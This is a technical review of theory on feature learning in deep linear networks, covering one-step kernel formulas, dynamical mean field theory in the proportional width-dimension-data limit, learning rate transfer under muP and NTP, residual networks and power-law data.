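A single gradient step is simple enough for an exact answer at every depth. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, prove it for the feature kernel, which measures how similar two inputs look to a hidden layer. If h_ℓ(x) is the vector of activations in layer ℓ, the kernel is Φ_ℓ(x, x′) = h_ℓ(x)·h_ℓ(x′)/m. At the start of training, it tends to x·x′ in every layer as the width grows. After one step from random weights on n examples with the square loss, it tends to

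$$\Phi_\ell(x,x')=x\cdot x'+\tau^2c_\ell\,(x\cdot g)(x'\cdot g),\qquad g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,\qquad c_\ell=\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

The vector g is the average of the inputs weighted by their targets, and the first step moves the predictor along it. The new term has rank one and makes two inputs more similar when the updated network gives them outputs of the same sign. The factor c_ℓ is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four hidden layers and 385 for the tenth. It depends on the layer's position but not on how many layers follow it.

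For one input, g = λ* and the formula gives 1 + s², 1 + 5s² and 1 + 14s², the squared norms from the binary calculation. The walks also explain why c_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ² in the general formula. The first step changes each of the ℓ matrices below layer ℓ. The change in matrix k adds a multiple of the backward vector to layer k, and this vector belongs to the walk straight down from layer H to layer k. On the way up to layer ℓ, the multiplication rule turns it into one vector for every walk that goes down to some layer t between k and ℓ and then up to layer ℓ. Each of the matrices 1 to t contributes to the walk with turning point t, so that walk's coefficient is ts. Products of two changes vanish because vectors from V are orthogonal to those from U.

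Bhandarkar and Hanin tested the formula on networks with ten hidden layers, using ten examples in 30 dimensions and τ = 0.5. At widths of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, they measured the change in each layer's kernel over 50 random initialisations. At large widths, the direction of the change matched the predicted rank-one matrix, and its size matched the factor c_ℓ.

The growth of the hidden layers also shows how depth affects the speed of training. For four matrices, the calculation that gave a coefficient of 3 + 12s² + s⁴ for three matrices gives

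$$4+40\,s^2+10\,s^4 .$$

A fair comparison across depths should fix how far the first step moves the predictor, since deeper networks move further for the same τ. If the first step takes the predictor from 0 to 0.3 with λ* = 1, the coefficient rises by 4 per cent with two hidden layers, 6 per cent with three and 16 per cent with ten. With the size of the first move fixed, the departure from the linear dynamics of a frozen kernel grows roughly in proportion to depth.

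### When the learned kernel predicts better

A changed kernel does not have to be a better one. To compare kernels, Bhandarkar and Hanin use kernel ridge regression, which fits the training data while penalising large functions. With K the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and those inputs, and β ≥ 0 the strength of the penalty, the fitted function is

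$$f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\beta I)^{-1}y .$$

They compare the fit from the initial kernel with the fit from the one-step kernel of layer ℓ. Both fits use the infinite-width limiting formulas, so the comparison tests the features, not the network's own output.

The one-step kernel on the training data is K + aKyyᵀK, with a = τ²c_ℓ/n². Because the new term has rank one, the inverse can be computed by hand, and the two fits differ only by a constant factor:

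$$f_{\text{one step}}(x)=\Big(1+\frac{\beta\,a\,p}{1+a\,q}\Big)f_{\text{initial}}(x),\qquad p=y^\top K(K+\beta I)^{-1}y,\quad q=y^\top K(K+\beta I)^{-1}Ky .$$

The factor is at least one, so feature learning scales up the predictions, while the ridge penalty shrinks them. At β = 0 the factor is exactly one, and feature learning does not change the predictions.

Ridge shrinks predictions most in directions where the inputs vary little, but the inflation is the same in every direction. For small β and a large first step, the two together restore predictions along the high-variance directions of the data and still shrink them along the others. This reduces bias, the error of the average prediction, but makes the fit more sensitive to noise.

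Bhandarkar and Hanin divide the inputs by √d. With this scaling, the inflation stays noticeable in high dimensions only if τ²c_ℓ/d does not tend to zero. With d = 1,000 and τ = 1, this quantity is 0.014 in the third hidden layer and about 1 in the fourteenth. A large first step or a deep layer can therefore make the inflation noticeable.

Whether inflation helps depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin let n and d grow with a fixed ratio ψ = n/d below one, after the width has gone to infinity. The inputs have variance 1 + γ in one direction, the spike, and variance 1 in all the others. The targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The relevant signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the squared cosine of the angle between the target and the spike, divided by the noise variance. Their theorem guarantees that some one-step fit beats every fit with the initial kernel if

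$$\frac{(1+\gamma\psi)^2}{\gamma(1+\gamma)(1-\psi)^2}<\mathrm{SNR}<\frac{(1+\gamma\psi)^3}{\gamma(1+\gamma)(1-\psi)^3}.$$

For ψ = 0.2, the window runs from 1.1 to 1.7 when γ = 1 and from 0.13 to 0.48 when γ = 10. As the spike gets stronger, the lower limit falls towards ψ²/(1 − ψ)², about 0.06 here, and the upper limit grows without bound. Below the lower limit, adding a little inflation to a weak penalty amplifies the noise more than it restores the signal. The proof needs the upper limit to ensure that a small ridge penalty lowers the test error of the initial kernel, and one-step features may also perform better outside the window.

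If the inputs are isotropic, meaning that their variance is the same in every direction, the best possible fit uses the initial kernel with β equal to the noise variance, and every fit with a one-step kernel is strictly worse when there is noise. Symmetry makes this plausible. With isotropic inputs, the test error is the same whichever direction the target points in, so it equals the average over random targets. In high dimensions, a random target of fixed length is close to a Gaussian one, and for Gaussian targets this ridge regression is the Bayesian posterior mean, which has the lowest average error of any method. The same holds if there is a spike perpendicular to the target.

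Bhandarkar and Hanin checked these formulas on 100 random datasets per setting, such as 1,500 examples in 3,000 dimensions. They caution that the result for isotropic inputs is specific to linear networks, since Jimmy Ba and colleagues had found that one step can improve a nonlinear two-layer network even on isotropic data. Their order of limits also removes the random part of the initial predictor, which would not vanish if the width grew only in proportion to d.

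## When width, input dimension and data grow together

The infinite-width limit of Chizat and colleagues fixes the number of inputs d and the number of examples n and sends the width m to infinity, so effects of size d/m vanish. These effects are small with 10 inputs and 10,000 neurons per layer. But when d is as large as m, the random initial predictor has about the same norm as the target, whereas in the limit it is zero. The limit also predicts the same loss for all wide networks, so it cannot explain why wider networks usually train better than narrower ones.

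Bordelon and Pehlevan keep these effects by letting the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, with fixed ratios

$$\nu=\frac md,\qquad \alpha=\frac nd .$$

This is the proportional limit. To describe a network with 2,000 neurons per layer, 1,000 inputs and 4,000 examples, one solves the limiting equations at ν = 2 and α = 4.

Since the dataset itself grows, the limit needs a model of the data. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the targets are λ*·x plus noise with standard deviation σ_ε, where the length of λ* is of order one. A network with H hidden layers computes

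$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0\,m}\;V^\top\,\frac{W_{H-1}}{\sqrt m}\cdots\frac{W_1}{\sqrt m}\;U\,x ,$$

where the W_ℓ are now the full middle matrices and all weights start as independent standard Gaussians. (The formula printed in the 2025 paper lacks a factor of √d, which the same authors' review, *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, includes.)

For γ₀ = 1 this is the μP network. A larger γ₀ shrinks the output, but the learning rates compensate, so the predictor's first change in a wide network with three weight matrices is −3τξ for every γ₀. To produce this change, the weights move γ₀ times as far as they do at γ₀ = 1. γ₀ therefore sets the strength of feature learning, and training becomes lazy as γ₀ goes to zero. Under μP, γ₀ is the same at every width, while NTP corresponds to γ₀ proportional to 1/√ν.

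### Unequal learning speeds

The simplest effect of order d/m is that a network learns some directions faster than others, even when the data treat all directions alike. With three weight matrices, the matrix that multiplies the gradient at the start of training is

$$K=I+\frac{U^\top U}{m}+\frac{U^\top W_1^\top W_1U}{m^2}.$$

For fixed d, each term of K tends to the identity, so K tends to 3I. If d grows with m at a fixed ratio ν = m/d, the off-diagonal entries of UᵀU/m are still only of order 1/√m, but each row has d − 1 of them, so their combined effect does not vanish. The eigenvalues of UᵀU/m then fill the interval from (1 − 1/√ν)² to (1 + 1/√ν)², following the Marchenko–Pastur law. The interval is 0.81 to 1.21 for ν = 100, 0.25 to 2.25 for ν = 4, and 0 to 4 for ν = 1. When ν < 1, U maps some input directions to zero, and the network can learn along those directions only by changing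 U.

The eigenvalues of K have mean 3 at every ν and variance 5/ν. This spread slows learning because the squared error in a direction with speed s decays like e^(−2st), and the slow directions increase the total error more than the fast ones reduce it. The random data have the same effect, since the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix spread out in the same way, with α in place of ν.

### Correlation and response functions

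The coefficient arrays of the fixed-data limit are not useful here, because the columns of U alone fill a fixed fraction of the first hidden layer's space. Bordelon and Pehlevan instead use dynamical mean field theory (DMFT), which tracks averages over neurons.

Training involves two signals in each hidden layer. The forward signal h_ℓ(κ) is the activation of layer ℓ when −ξ(κ), the descent direction for the predictor, is the network's input. The backward signal g_ℓ(κ) starts from g_H = V and passes down through the transposed matrices. Each step adds a multiple of g_(ℓ+1)h_ℓᵀ to W_ℓ. The correlation functions compare a signal at two steps:

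$$C^h_\ell(\kappa,\kappa')=\frac1m\,h_\ell(\kappa)\cdot h_\ell(\kappa'),\qquad C^g_\ell(\kappa,\kappa')=\frac1m\,g_\ell(\kappa)\cdot g_\ell(\kappa').$$

For the input layer, the corresponding function is ξ(κ)·ξ(κ′).

The response functions measure how long a disturbance lasts. Suppose one adds a small amount to a neuron's backward signal at step κ′ and continues training. R^h_ℓ(κ, κ′) is the resulting change in the same neuron's forward signal at step κ, divided by the size of the disturbance and averaged over neurons. R^g_ℓ is the same quantity with the two signals exchanged. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* starts from the simpler linear system dh/dt = −Mh, where M is a fixed random matrix. Its response depends only on the elapsed time t − t′ and equals the average of e^(−μ(t−t′)) over the eigenvalues μ of M. In a network, training changes the matrices, so the response depends on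 both times and one has to solve for correlations and responses together.

In the proportional limit, the correlation functions, the response functions and the loss are deterministic, but the predictor is not. Two networks trained from different seeds on the same data have nearly the same loss at every step but compute different functions.

### The equations for a single neuron

The cavity method, which adds one neuron to a layer of a large network, gives a quick derivation. The new neuron's weights are independent of the other neurons' activity before it was added, so the sum of the signals it receives is Gaussian. The new neuron also changes each of the m neurons in the next layer by about 1/√m. These changes return through the same weights, which contribute another factor of 1/√m, so the m contributions add up to an effect of order one.

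For a neuron in a middle layer, the result is

$$\begin{aligned}
h_\ell(\kappa)&=u_\ell(\kappa)+\sum_{\kappa'\le\kappa}R^h_{\ell-1}(\kappa,\kappa')\,g_\ell(\kappa')+\tau\gamma_0\sum_{\kappa'<\kappa}C^h_{\ell-1}(\kappa,\kappa')\,g_\ell(\kappa'),\\
g_\ell(\kappa)&=r_\ell(\kappa)+\sum_{\kappa'<\kappa}R^g_{\ell+1}(\kappa,\kappa')\,h_\ell(\kappa')+\tau\gamma_0\sum_{\kappa'<\kappa}C^g_{\ell+1}(\kappa,\kappa')\,h_\ell(\kappa').
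\end{aligned}$$

The Gaussian term u_ℓ is noise from the initial random matrix, and its covariance between two steps is C^h_(ℓ−1). The term with R^h is the echo. The last term comes from what training has added to the matrix, and only this term contains the step size explicitly. The backward equation has the same three parts.

In the earlier example with one input, τ = 0.1, γ₀ = 1 and target slope 1, the descent direction at the second forward pass is −ξ = 0.7. The first layer's forward signal is then 0.7(J₀ + 0.1K₁), and the recursion for Z gives

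$$h_2=\underbrace{0.7\,J_1+0.07\,K_2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{0.07\,K_0}_{\text{echo}}+\underbrace{0.07\,K_0}_{\text{training}} .$$

The echo is the K₀ that appears when Z undoes the last step of K₁. Its coefficient is the response function, because adding a small amount to the backward signal K₁ changes the forward signal by 0.07 times that amount. The noise has variance 0.49 + 0.0049, which equals C^h₁(1, 1). The fixed-data limit and DMFT thus describe the same vectors in two ways.

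The width enters through the first hidden layer:

$$h_1(\kappa)=u_1(\kappa)+\frac{1}{\nu\gamma_0}\sum_{\kappa'\le\kappa}R^h_0(\kappa,\kappa')\,g_1(\kappa')+\tau\gamma_0\sum_{\kappa'<\kappa}C^h_0(\kappa,\kappa')\,g_1(\kappa').$$

The factor 1/(νγ₀) appears at step zero with unlimited data. The descent direction is λ* − λ(0), where λ(0) = Uᵀg₁/(γ₀m). Multiplying λ(0) by U gives UUᵀg₁/(γ₀m), which contains g₁ times d/(γ₀m) = 1/(νγ₀). This term arises because each neuron's backward signal travels down to the d inputs and returns, with R^h₀(0, 0) = −1. The published equations take all sums over κ′ < κ only, which would omit this term. The sums for the forward echoes also need to include κ′ = κ.

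### Three parts of the test loss

Let the test loss be the mean squared error on new examples, |λ* − λ|² + σ_ε². The error vector is linear in the target, in the noise due to the first-layer weights and in the noise due to the data. Let R^w and R^x be its responses to the two kinds of noise, and let C^Δ(s, s′) be the average over training examples of the product of their errors at steps s and s′. Then

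$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L(\kappa)=\;&\sigma_\varepsilon^2+|\lambda^*|^2\Big(\sum_{s}R^w(\kappa,s)\Big)^2\\
&+\frac{1}{\nu\gamma_0^2}\sum_{s,s'}R^w(\kappa,s)\,R^w(\kappa,s')\,C^g_1(s,s')\\
&+\frac1\alpha\sum_{s,s'}R^x(\kappa,s)\,R^x(\kappa,s')\,C^\Delta(s,s').
\end{aligned}$$

The term with |λ*|² is the bias, the loss that would remain after averaging the predictor over many networks and many datasets. The term with 1/(νγ₀²) is the variance due to limited width, and the term with 1/α is the variance due to limited data. The response functions also depend on ν and α, so these terms do not fully separate the effects of width and data, and averaging many narrow networks does not produce the predictor of a wide one.

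At step zero the width term is the squared length of the random initial predictor, 1/(νγ₀²), which equals 1 when γ₀ = 1 and ν = 1. Under NTP this squared length does not decrease as width grows. The term 1/(νγ₀²) also diverges as γ₀ goes to zero, so Bordelon and Pehlevan subtract the initial predictor from the output when they study lazy training.

With this subtraction, one step of lazy training has a simple closed form. For three weight matrices, |λ*| = 1 and no label noise, the test loss after the first step is

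$$\mathcal L(1)=(1-3\tau)^2+\frac{5\tau^2}{\nu}\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)+\frac{9\tau^2}{\alpha}.$$

The 9 is the square of the average speed 3, and the 5 is the variance of the eigenvalues of K multiplied by ν. For τ = 0.1:

| ν | α | Bias | Limited width | Limited data | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0.55 |
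| ∞ | ∞ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

### Letting the width ratio go to infinity

As ν goes to infinity at fixed γ₀, the random initial predictor, the echo through the inputs and the width variance all vanish. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that this recovers the usual infinite-width limit, in which the width goes to infinity first. The hidden-layer equations become those of the fixed-data limit, as the example with J₁ and K₂ illustrates. The ratio α still appears, but only in the average over random datasets. For a particular dataset, the deterministic network of Chizat and colleagues gives the path directly.

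The one-step calculation also connects the two limits at finite width. With d fixed, the variation in speed adds 5(d + 3)τ²/m to the expected loss, to leading order in 1/m. For d = 1 this is 20τ²/m, the term found earlier for a single input. For large d it becomes 5τ²/ν. The bound C/m in the fixed-data theorem is therefore consistent with DMFT, but C contains a factor of d.

The same difference appears in the walks through the layers. In the fixed-data limit, a walk moves only between hidden layers. If d and n grow with m, a walk can also turn around at the inputs and the training examples, as if they were two further layers. A return trip from the first hidden layer through the inputs has weight d/m = 1/ν, and a return trip from a training example through the inputs has weight d/n = 1/α.

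The fixed-data theorem holds for any dataset with bounded inputs, bounds the error, and gives the whole vector λ and the distribution of individual weights. Its limit is gradient descent on a network that one can write down before training. DMFT assumes Gaussian data and predicts losses and averages rather than the predictor, and its equations depend on the entire training history. But it applies to networks whose width is comparable to d, where the fixed-data limit is a poor approximation.

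### Wider networks and the best learning rate

Carrying a learning rate over from a small model to a large one relies on the large model performing better and having about the same best learning rate. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, no earlier theory had captured both. The fixed-data limit can show that the best rate converges, but not how the loss changes with width.

Bordelon and Pehlevan solved their equations for networks with four hidden layers and compared the results with simulated training. Under μP, wider networks converged faster and the best learning rate barely changed with ν. Under NTP, the best rate rose with width, and at a fixed rate, wider networks can train more slowly because they learn features more weakly.

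The speed at the end of training accounts for most of this. Near a minimum, gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − τs, where s is the current speed, so it is stable only for τ below 2/s. In the one-input example with target slope 3, the final speed is about 15 for γ₀ = 1, which gives a largest stable rate of about 0.13. For a lazy network, the final speed is 3 and the largest stable rate is about 0.67. Under μP, γ₀ does not depend on width, so the largest stable rate does not change as the network widens. Under NTP, widening the network lowers γ₀ and raises the largest stable rate from about 0.13 towards 0.67.

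For large γ₀ and three weight matrices, the final speed grows like γ₀^(4/3), so under NTP the largest stable learning rate grows like ν^(2/3) until the network is wide enough to be lazy. Bordelon and Pehlevan give the exponent of ν as 1 − 1/L, which agrees if L counts weight matrices, although elsewhere in their paper L counts hidden layers.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* makes a stronger claim, without a detailed proof, that the best learning rate under NTP grows without bound. This does not fit the first-step calculation, in which each layer moves the output by −τξ at every width, or the plateau that Bordelon and Pehlevan found. The paper's results for μP and for PyTorch's default scaling are better supported. In its simulations with a single input and widths from 128 to 8,192, the best rate under μP approached its limit like 1/√m up to about 1,000 neurons and faster after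 that, which the paper does not explain. Under the default scaling, the best rate fell roughly like 1/m.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) extends DMFT to the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, using the same method that predicts outlier eigenvalues of the weight matrices. In linear networks with two hidden layers, this eigenvalue predicts the largest stable learning rate. Its growth during training is nearly the same at all widths under μP but depends strongly on ν under NTP. It grows faster at larger learning rates until training reaches the edge of stability.

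### Reused data and fresh batches

When gradient descent uses the same n examples at every step, their errors shrink faster than the errors on new examples. In the DMFT equations, the error on a training example is

$$\Delta(\kappa)=\Delta_{\rm new}(\kappa)+\frac1\alpha\sum_{\kappa'<\kappa}R^x(\kappa,\kappa')\,\Delta(\kappa').$$

The first term has the same distribution as the error on a new example. The sum is the effect of the example's own contribution to earlier steps. In one step, an example with |x|² ≈ d changes its own prediction by about 3τ/α times its error, so R^x(1, 0) is −3τ in a very wide network. With α = 2 and τ = 0.1, one step lowers the training loss from 1 to 0.35 and the test loss from 1 to 0.535.

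This gap widens over many steps. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculations, networks fit small datasets faster than large ones, and the test loss can fall and then rise when networks train for a long time on too few examples.

Online training draws a fresh batch of B examples at every step, and B/d replaces α. The memory term disappears, and the noise from different batches is independent. Small batches still slow training because their noise accumulates, but the loss has no floor if training is stable. Increasing either the width or the batch size steadily lowers the loss.

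### Residual networks and infinite depth

In a residual network, each hidden layer adds a correction to the layer before it, so a middle matrix acts as I + (b/√H)W/√m for some constant b. The factor 1/√H keeps the signal bounded as the depth grows. At the start of training, each correction is a random vector nearly perpendicular to the current signal, and its squared length is b²/H times that of the signal. After H layers, the squared length of the signal has grown by a factor of about (1 + b²/H)^H. For b = 1, this factor is 2.65 at H = 20 and tends to e as H increases. Without the 1/√H, the squared length would grow by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, for b = 1 and H = 20.

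Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same contrast in learning rates. As depth increased, the best rate changed by several orders of magnitude with unscaled branches but hardly changed with branches scaled by 1/√H and b = 1.25. With residual connections, their theory needs the responses between every pair of layers, because the signal includes all the earlier corrections. As H goes to infinity, the signal becomes a random process in a continuous depth variable, driven by Brownian motion plus a drift from echoes and training. They report the same limit whether the depth or the width goes to infinity first.

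By contrast, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that nonlinear residual networks with the same scaling have an infinite-depth limit in which the echoes vanish. Their proof assumes that certain covariances do not degenerate, and it bounds the echoes by a higher power of 1/H than the trained part.

By a direct estimate, the echoes in the linear network seem large enough to keep. After one step, the forward signal contains multiples of the backward signals from all lower layers, and together these terms are of order one. Each of these backward signals has passed through Wᵀ with a factor b/√H. Multiplying by W, again with a factor b/√H, returns b²/H times the backward signal. This is the same order as the layer's trained part, so the echoes of H layers add up to order one. The practical difference may be small. When Yao and colleagues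 replaced the initial backward weights with independent copies in networks trained on images, the loss curves stayed close to the originals even at moderate depth.

### Data with a power-law spectrum

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. A common model gives the k-th input coordinate a variance proportional to k^(−a) and a share of the target's variance proportional to k^(−aβ−1). A small β makes the task hard because much of the target lies in directions where the inputs barely vary. Under this model, the loss of linear regression trained by gradient flow decays like t^(−β).

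A linear network under μP can do better because its speed increases as it trains. Let K(t) be that speed and T(t) its integral over time. The loss is about T^(−β), as in linear regression with T as the clock. The squared norms of the layers grow at the rate −2λ·ξ, which for these data is comparable to the loss itself. For β < 1 the integral of the loss diverges, so the speed keeps growing. If T grows like t^χ, the loss decays like t^(−βχ) and the speed grows like t^(1−βχ). The integral of the speed then grows like t^(2−βχ), so χ = 2 − βχ and

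$$\chi=\frac{2}{1+\beta},\qquad \mathcal L(t)\sim t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}\qquad(\beta<1).$$

For β = 0.5 the loss decays like t^(−2/3) instead of t^(−1/2), so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as long instead of 10,000. For β > 1 the integral of the loss is finite, the speed levels off, and the exponent is still β.

Bordelon and Pehlevan found that simulations of networks with four hidden layers agreed with this exponent, and concluded that it does not depend on depth. Their derivation keeps only the first correction to the speed, which is proportional to γ₀². This is accurate enough for two weight matrices. With three, the balanced equation for λ implies that the speed eventually grows like |λ|^(4/3) instead of |λ|, and the same argument then gives an exponent of 3β/(1 + 2β), or 3/4 for β = 0.5. The exponent at very long times may therefore depend on depth.

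These results describe infinitely wide networks. A finite-width network follows the faster curve for a while and then falls behind. The version of DMFT for power-law data is approximate because the inputs have no single dimension to send to infinity, but it became accurate at widths and batch sizes of only about 16.

### Proofs and their reach

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive their equations with a path integral. They write the probability of a whole training run as an integral, average it over the random weights and data, and keep the contribution that dominates as d grows. They do not bound the error from dropping the rest, so the evidence for the result is its agreement with simulations. Yao and colleagues call DMFT an insightful heuristic for this reason.

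Mathematicians have proved DMFT equations in related settings, mostly for networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons as d and n grow in proportion. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) covers a continuous-time model of training with small, reused batches, for generalised linear models and two-layer networks. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) applies a general theory of first-order methods to gradient descent in deeper networks.

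*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* proves a limit in which the width grows, under assumptions that allow linear activations. But it fixes the dataset and requires the ratio of the hidden state's dimension to the total number of neurons to go to zero. In its experiments, the limit changed when this ratio stayed constant, which is the analogue of finite ν. The constants in its error bound grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps.

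None of these theorems covers a deep linear network with m, d and n in proportion. A proof for a fixed number of steps looks feasible, because each step only multiplies vectors by Gaussian matrices and their transposes, and Gaussian conditioning handles such products when the dimensions grow in proportion. Nonlinear networks are harder. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study two-layer networks with squared activations and width proportional to d in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*. Their equations, which they also derive without full rigour, still contain matrices whose size grows with d, and they believe the equations cannot be reduced to a few functions of time.

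The linear theory also assumes that the number of outputs stays fixed as the width grows. Lauditi and colleagues point out that a language model can have about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and a width of 768. Their results for linear networks whose number of outputs grows with the width cover only a single gradient step.

### The cost of solving the equations

For T training steps, DMFT for a linear network without residual connections needs memory proportional to HT² and computing time proportional to HT³. With two hidden layers and 20 steps, the memory holds about a dozen 20-by-20 arrays, whatever the values of m, d and n. Residual networks need H times as much of both. For nonlinear residual networks, the earlier theory tracks every example separately, which multiplies the memory by n² and the time by n³.

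Bordelon and Pehlevan compare this with ordinary full-batch training, which takes time proportional to Hm²nT. By that count, for m = n = 1,000, solving the equations is faster for up to about 30,000 steps. But the count overstates the time training needs, because a linear network's weight updates depend on the data only through ξ. One can compute ξ once per step and then update the weights in time proportional to Hm², so for these sizes training becomes faster than solving the equations after roughly 1,000 steps.
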